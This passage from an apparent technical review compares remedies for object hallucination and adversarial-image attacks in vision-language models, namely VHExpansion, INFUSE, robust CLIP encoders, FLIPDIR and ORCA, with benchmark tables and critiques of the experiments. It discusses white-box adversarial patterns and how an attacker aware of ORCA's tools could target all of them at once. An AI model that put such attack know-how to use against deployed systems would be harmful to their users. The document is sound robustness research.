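The altered images may have contributed little to the large gain on POPE, because the expanded set also contained negated and reworded questions and twenty times as many cases. Hallucination cases made up about 5% of the training examples in the run with the 200 original cases and half in the run with the expanded set. Both runs went through their data once, apparently at the same learning rate, which Liu and colleagues chose because it worked well with the expanded set. A fairer control would have repeated the 200 original cases twenty times.

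Learning to handle negation could by itself explain much of the gain. On POPE's clean photographs, most of LLaVA-1.5's failed pairs came from giving the same answer to a question and its negation. A model that answered the original questions no better than before, but always reversed its answer for the negation, would score 0.861 on these photographs. POPE uses a single question template, so a few hundred examples could plausibly teach a model to do this. The score on VHTest, which has eight kinds of question, rose by only 0.019, and that could be chance.

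The fine-tuned model must also have improved on POPE's altered images. If at most half of the evaluation images were clean, even a perfect score on those would mean a score of at least 0.42 on the rest, compared with 0.017 under I-FGSM before fine-tuning. But training on negation would help here too, because that kind of failure was even more common under attack. The paper also doesn't specify whether Liu and colleagues computed new patterns for the fine-tuned model. If they reused the old ones, the model was tested only against patterns made for an earlier version of it.

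Training and testing also overlap somewhat. A random sample of 200 POPE cases includes questions about roughly a third of the 500 photographs, and the other questions about those photographs stayed in the evaluation.

No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the altered images. That would require fine-tuning one model on negated questions with clean images and another on altered images without negated questions, using the same number of examples for each. Testers would then have to report results on clean and altered images separately, using patterns computed for each fine-tuned model.

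### INFUSE: training towards an average of masked views

INFUSE, which Sarker and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses altered images in its training objective. Its first stage makes 100 copies of an image, each with a random 97% of the patches masked. If the image has 576 patches, each copy shows about 17 of them, and each patch is visible in about three copies. INFUSE then averages the embeddings of all 100 copies and adjusts the connector to move the full image's embedding towards that average.

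Let a be the cosine similarity between the full image's embedding and the average. Let b be its similarity to the embedding that the connector produced for the same image one training step earlier. The program minimises

−log( e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ)) ), with τ = 0.07.

The loss falls as a rises and as b falls. Sarker and colleagues include b to make the connector change, but it probably has little effect. One step changes the connector only slightly, so the two embeddings are almost identical, and the cosine is nearly flat at that point, as it is at the start of VHExpansion's adversarial search.

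The first stage also trains the language model on text. This training moves the model's internal state for its own description closer to its state for a description corrected by people, and further from its states for hallucinated descriptions. The second stage uses no altered images. It trains the model to match each image with its caption rather than others in the batch, and to write the corrected caption.

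Sarker and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 images in 6.2 GPU-hours, and it needs no extra computation when it runs. They tested it on AMBER using CHAIR, the percentage of objects mentioned in a model's descriptions that are not in the image.

| CHAIR on AMBER | Before | After stage 1 | After both stages | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 63% |
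| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 51% |

The models didn't achieve this by describing less. LLaVA-1.6's descriptions stayed about the same length and covered 68.1% of the objects in the images, up from 61.0%.

Most of the improvement came with the second stage. The first stage, which uses masked images, accounts for 14% to 37% of the total, and some of that came from the text training. On the same data, DPO, a standard method that trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, lowered LLaVA-1.6's CHAIR to 6.3, slightly more than stage 1 did. The ablation has no run with stage 2 alone, so it doesn't show whether stage 2 needs stage 1.

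A test that varied only the number of copies in the average gives better evidence that the masked images help. LLaVA-1.6's final CHAIR fell from 4.2 with 10 copies to 3.7 with 25, 3.3 with 50 and 3.1 with 100, then rose slightly to 3.2 with 200. This roughly fits the idea that a less noisy average makes a better target, since the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. The paper doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the steady fall from 10 to 100 copies is hard to attribute to the text training.

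Results on AMBER's yes/no questions about attributes show no sign that a target made from nearly hidden images erases fine detail, such as the spots on a butterfly's wings. On those questions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 81.5 to 82.1 for LLaVA-1.6 and from 82.5 to 84.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Vision encoders trained against adversarial images

INFUSE leaves the vision encoder as it was, although a computed pattern enters the model through the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared encoders that have themselves gone through adversarial training. At each step of such training, a program computes the pattern δ that most increases the loss L, then updates the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

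min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ) ]

The encoders differ in where this training starts. FARE and Sim-CLIP start with an ordinary CLIP encoder and retrain it while keeping its embeddings close to the old ones, so that it can replace CLIP in an existing model. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images and captions. Malik and colleagues connected it to a language model using LLaVA-1.5's usual training procedure. In another version, they also trained the connector and the language model on adversarial images.

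The table gives F1 scores on POPE and average accuracy on four general question sets. The last column shows results under a strong white-box attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | POPE F1, clean | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.4 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 77.1 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 74.3 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 83.4 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, further adversarial training | 84.8 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

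On POPE's clean photographs, every adversarially trained encoder did worse than CLIP, but some lost much less than others. FARE scored more than nine points below CLIP. The best version of AdvXLCLIP-L scored less than two points below it and resisted the attack about twice as well as FARE. Malik and colleagues write that adversarial training improves a model's grounding in the image, but this holds only in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP.

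Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text. An encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone scored only 36.6% on the clean questions and 10.1% under attack, but it is also a smaller network, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of data type from that of scale.

Reading accuracy fell most with the weaker encoders. On TextVQA, accuracy on unaltered images was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. Installing one of these encoders to prevent misread signs and invoices could therefore cause more of them. The most useful comparison for hallucination testing would be how often each model reports absent objects under attack, but the POPE scores are all for unaltered images.

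Malik and colleagues report a negative result that bears on VHExpansion. When they kept the ordinary CLIP encoder and adversarially trained the rest of the model, accuracy on questions about clean images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the same type of encoder. Their training was much lighter and the two attacks differ, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that the score of 0.711 would hold up against newly computed patterns.

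### Steering the model while it runs

FLIPDIR is the correction that Jung and colleagues apply to a model's internal state at uncertain steps. It leaves the model's parameters alone and weakens the eight directions linked to changed answers. To find these directions, they compare the internal states for the original and altered images at the end of the prompt. If h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer and the columns of U are the eight directions, the correction is

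h′ = h − α · U Uᵀ h.

The product U Uᵀ h is the part of h that lies along those directions, and α sets how much of it to remove. With a state of (3, 4), a single direction (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the corrected state is (1.5, 4). The correction starts when the margin between the two most likely next tokens drops below 0.3 and stops when it rises above 0.7.

Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and everyday image change, FLIPDIR restored 44% to 67% of the answers that the change had flipped. It also altered 6% to 30% of the answers to the original images, which needed no correction. Jung and colleagues combine recovery and preservation into one score, and FLIPDIR beat the best rival method on that score in all 18 cases, by an average of 2.8 points out of 100.

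That score gives flipped answers the same weight however rare they are. Suppose a change flips a share f of a model's answers, and FLIPDIR restores a share F of the flipped answers and keeps a share N of the stable ones. FLIPDIR then makes answers more consistent overall only if f · F is larger than (1 − f) · (1 − N). For Qwen3-VL-8B on robot scenes with a smudged lens, F is 66.3% and N is 94.0%, so the method helps if the smudge flips more than about 8% of the answers. For Gemma 3 12B on science questions with exposure shifts, F is 50.0% and N is 69.1%, so it helps only if the shift flips more than about 38%. A single mild exposure shift may well flip fewer answers than that, and FLIPDIR would then disturb more answers than it restored.

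The method is designed to restore the model's original answer, whether or not it was right, so it can also undo the roughly 30% of flips that happened to correct a mistake.

FLIPDIR adds an estimated 8% to the computation needed to run the model, while visual contrastive decoding doubles it. Preparation is more demanding, because FLIPDIR needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and type of change, and building the collections took about 353,000 model calls. It also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with GPT-5.5 or other closed models available only through their makers' services.

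### Cross-checking with other vision models

An outside user can still compare a closed model's answers with those of other models. *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) automates this with an 11-billion-parameter language model. It reads text replies from the vision-language model under test and from three smaller tools, but never receives the image. The tools are the object detector DETR and two vision-language models, PaliGemma and BLIP.

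Suppose the question is whether a photograph of a frisbee includes a person. The detector finds nobody, but the main model's caption suggests that someone may have thrown the frisbee. Because these outputs conflict, ORCA prompts the main model to describe the supposed person. If the reply mentions a brown shirt, ORCA then queries all the vision models about what is wearing a brown shirt. It repeats this for up to three rounds, and if the replies still conflict, it bases its answer on the record of the whole exchange.

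Yu and colleagues tested ORCA with three older models on 300 questions from each version of POPE. These are the results for the version with randomly chosen absent objects:

| Accuracy on POPE | Alone | With ORCA |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 54.0% | 94.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 75.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 90.3% | 94.0% |

Three models of very different quality end up within a point of each other, so the tools probably account for most of their performance. DETR learned to detect objects from COCO's labels, and POPE's answers come from the same labels. The gains are therefore likely to be smaller for pictures from elsewhere or for objects outside COCO's categories. The amount of computation ORCA needs also grows quickly, because every follow-up question goes to four vision models and the language model has to assess each reply.

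### Protection against blur and protection against computed patterns

The remedies have faced quite different alterations.

| Remedy | Everyday changes | Computed patterns | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHExpansion's fine-tuning | No results | Tested, perhaps only on old patterns | None |
| INFUSE | Tested on noise, masking, cropping and rotation | No results | None |
| Adversarially trained encoders | Tested on 15 types | Tested on new patterns | None beyond the encoder itself |
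| FLIPDIR | Tested on mild camera and software changes | No results | About 8% more computation |
| ORCA | Tested mainly as a defence against patterns | Tested on patterns made with other models | Many calls to several models |

Adversarially trained encoders are the only remedy covered here with detailed results for both common and adversarial alterations, and those results give reason not to assume that protection against one kind also protects against the other. Malik and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 changes to images from VQAv2, a general question set. The table shows how much of its accuracy each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels.

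| Loss from level 1 to level 5 | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 7.8% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| Low contrast | 13.3% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.2% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.4% | 1.9% | −0.7% |

Both robust encoders handled compression better than CLIP, but handled fog, low contrast and blur worse. This is probably because adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore faint differences between pixels. JPEG compression mostly removes faint texture, which such an encoder hardly uses. Fog and low contrast make the edges of real objects faint, so the encoder may miss the objects too. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

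INFUSE's effect on damaged images is harder to judge. With INFUSE, 28.2% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of clean AMBER images contained an invented object. The rate was 30.1% after rotation, 35.1% with 60% of the patches masked and 39.0% with Gaussian noise. The rate with noise was higher than the 36.4% for clean images without INFUSE, but Sarker and colleagues give no figures for LLaVA-1.5 without INFUSE under the same noise. For LLaVA-1.6, they plot both the trained and untrained versions, and stage 1 lowers the hallucination rate under perturbation. Because INFUSE doesn't change the encoder, a computed pattern can displace the encoder's output as far as before, and any protection would have to come from the connector or the language model.

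ORCA raised accuracy on POPE by an average of 20.1 percentage points on images with adversarial patterns and 22.2 points, averaged over nine results, on clean images. It therefore seems to correct about as many errors with a pattern as without one, which is useful but isn't evidence that it specifically resists attacks. Yu and colleagues computed their patterns on two other models and relied on the patterns to transfer. Someone who knew which tools ORCA consults could compute a pattern against all of them at once.

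Random noise can also serve as a defence, because it can undo a computed pattern. Malik and colleagues added noise to each image before it reached an ordinary CLIP-based model. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The defence still worked when the attacker prepared for it by averaging over many noisy copies, but they caution that it does not hold against an attacker who knows everything about the system and adapts to it.

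Combining encoders doesn't solve the problem either. Malik and colleagues gave a model both CLIP and AdvXL-H, another adversarially trained encoder. Its POPE score on clean images was 86.7, slightly above CLIP's 86.4. Under a simpler attack at 8/255, though, its average accuracy on three question sets was 16.7%, about the same as with CLIP alone (17.1%) and far below AdvXL-H alone (28.8%). The language model receives both encoders' output, so a pattern that disrupts only CLIP can still cause a wrong answer.
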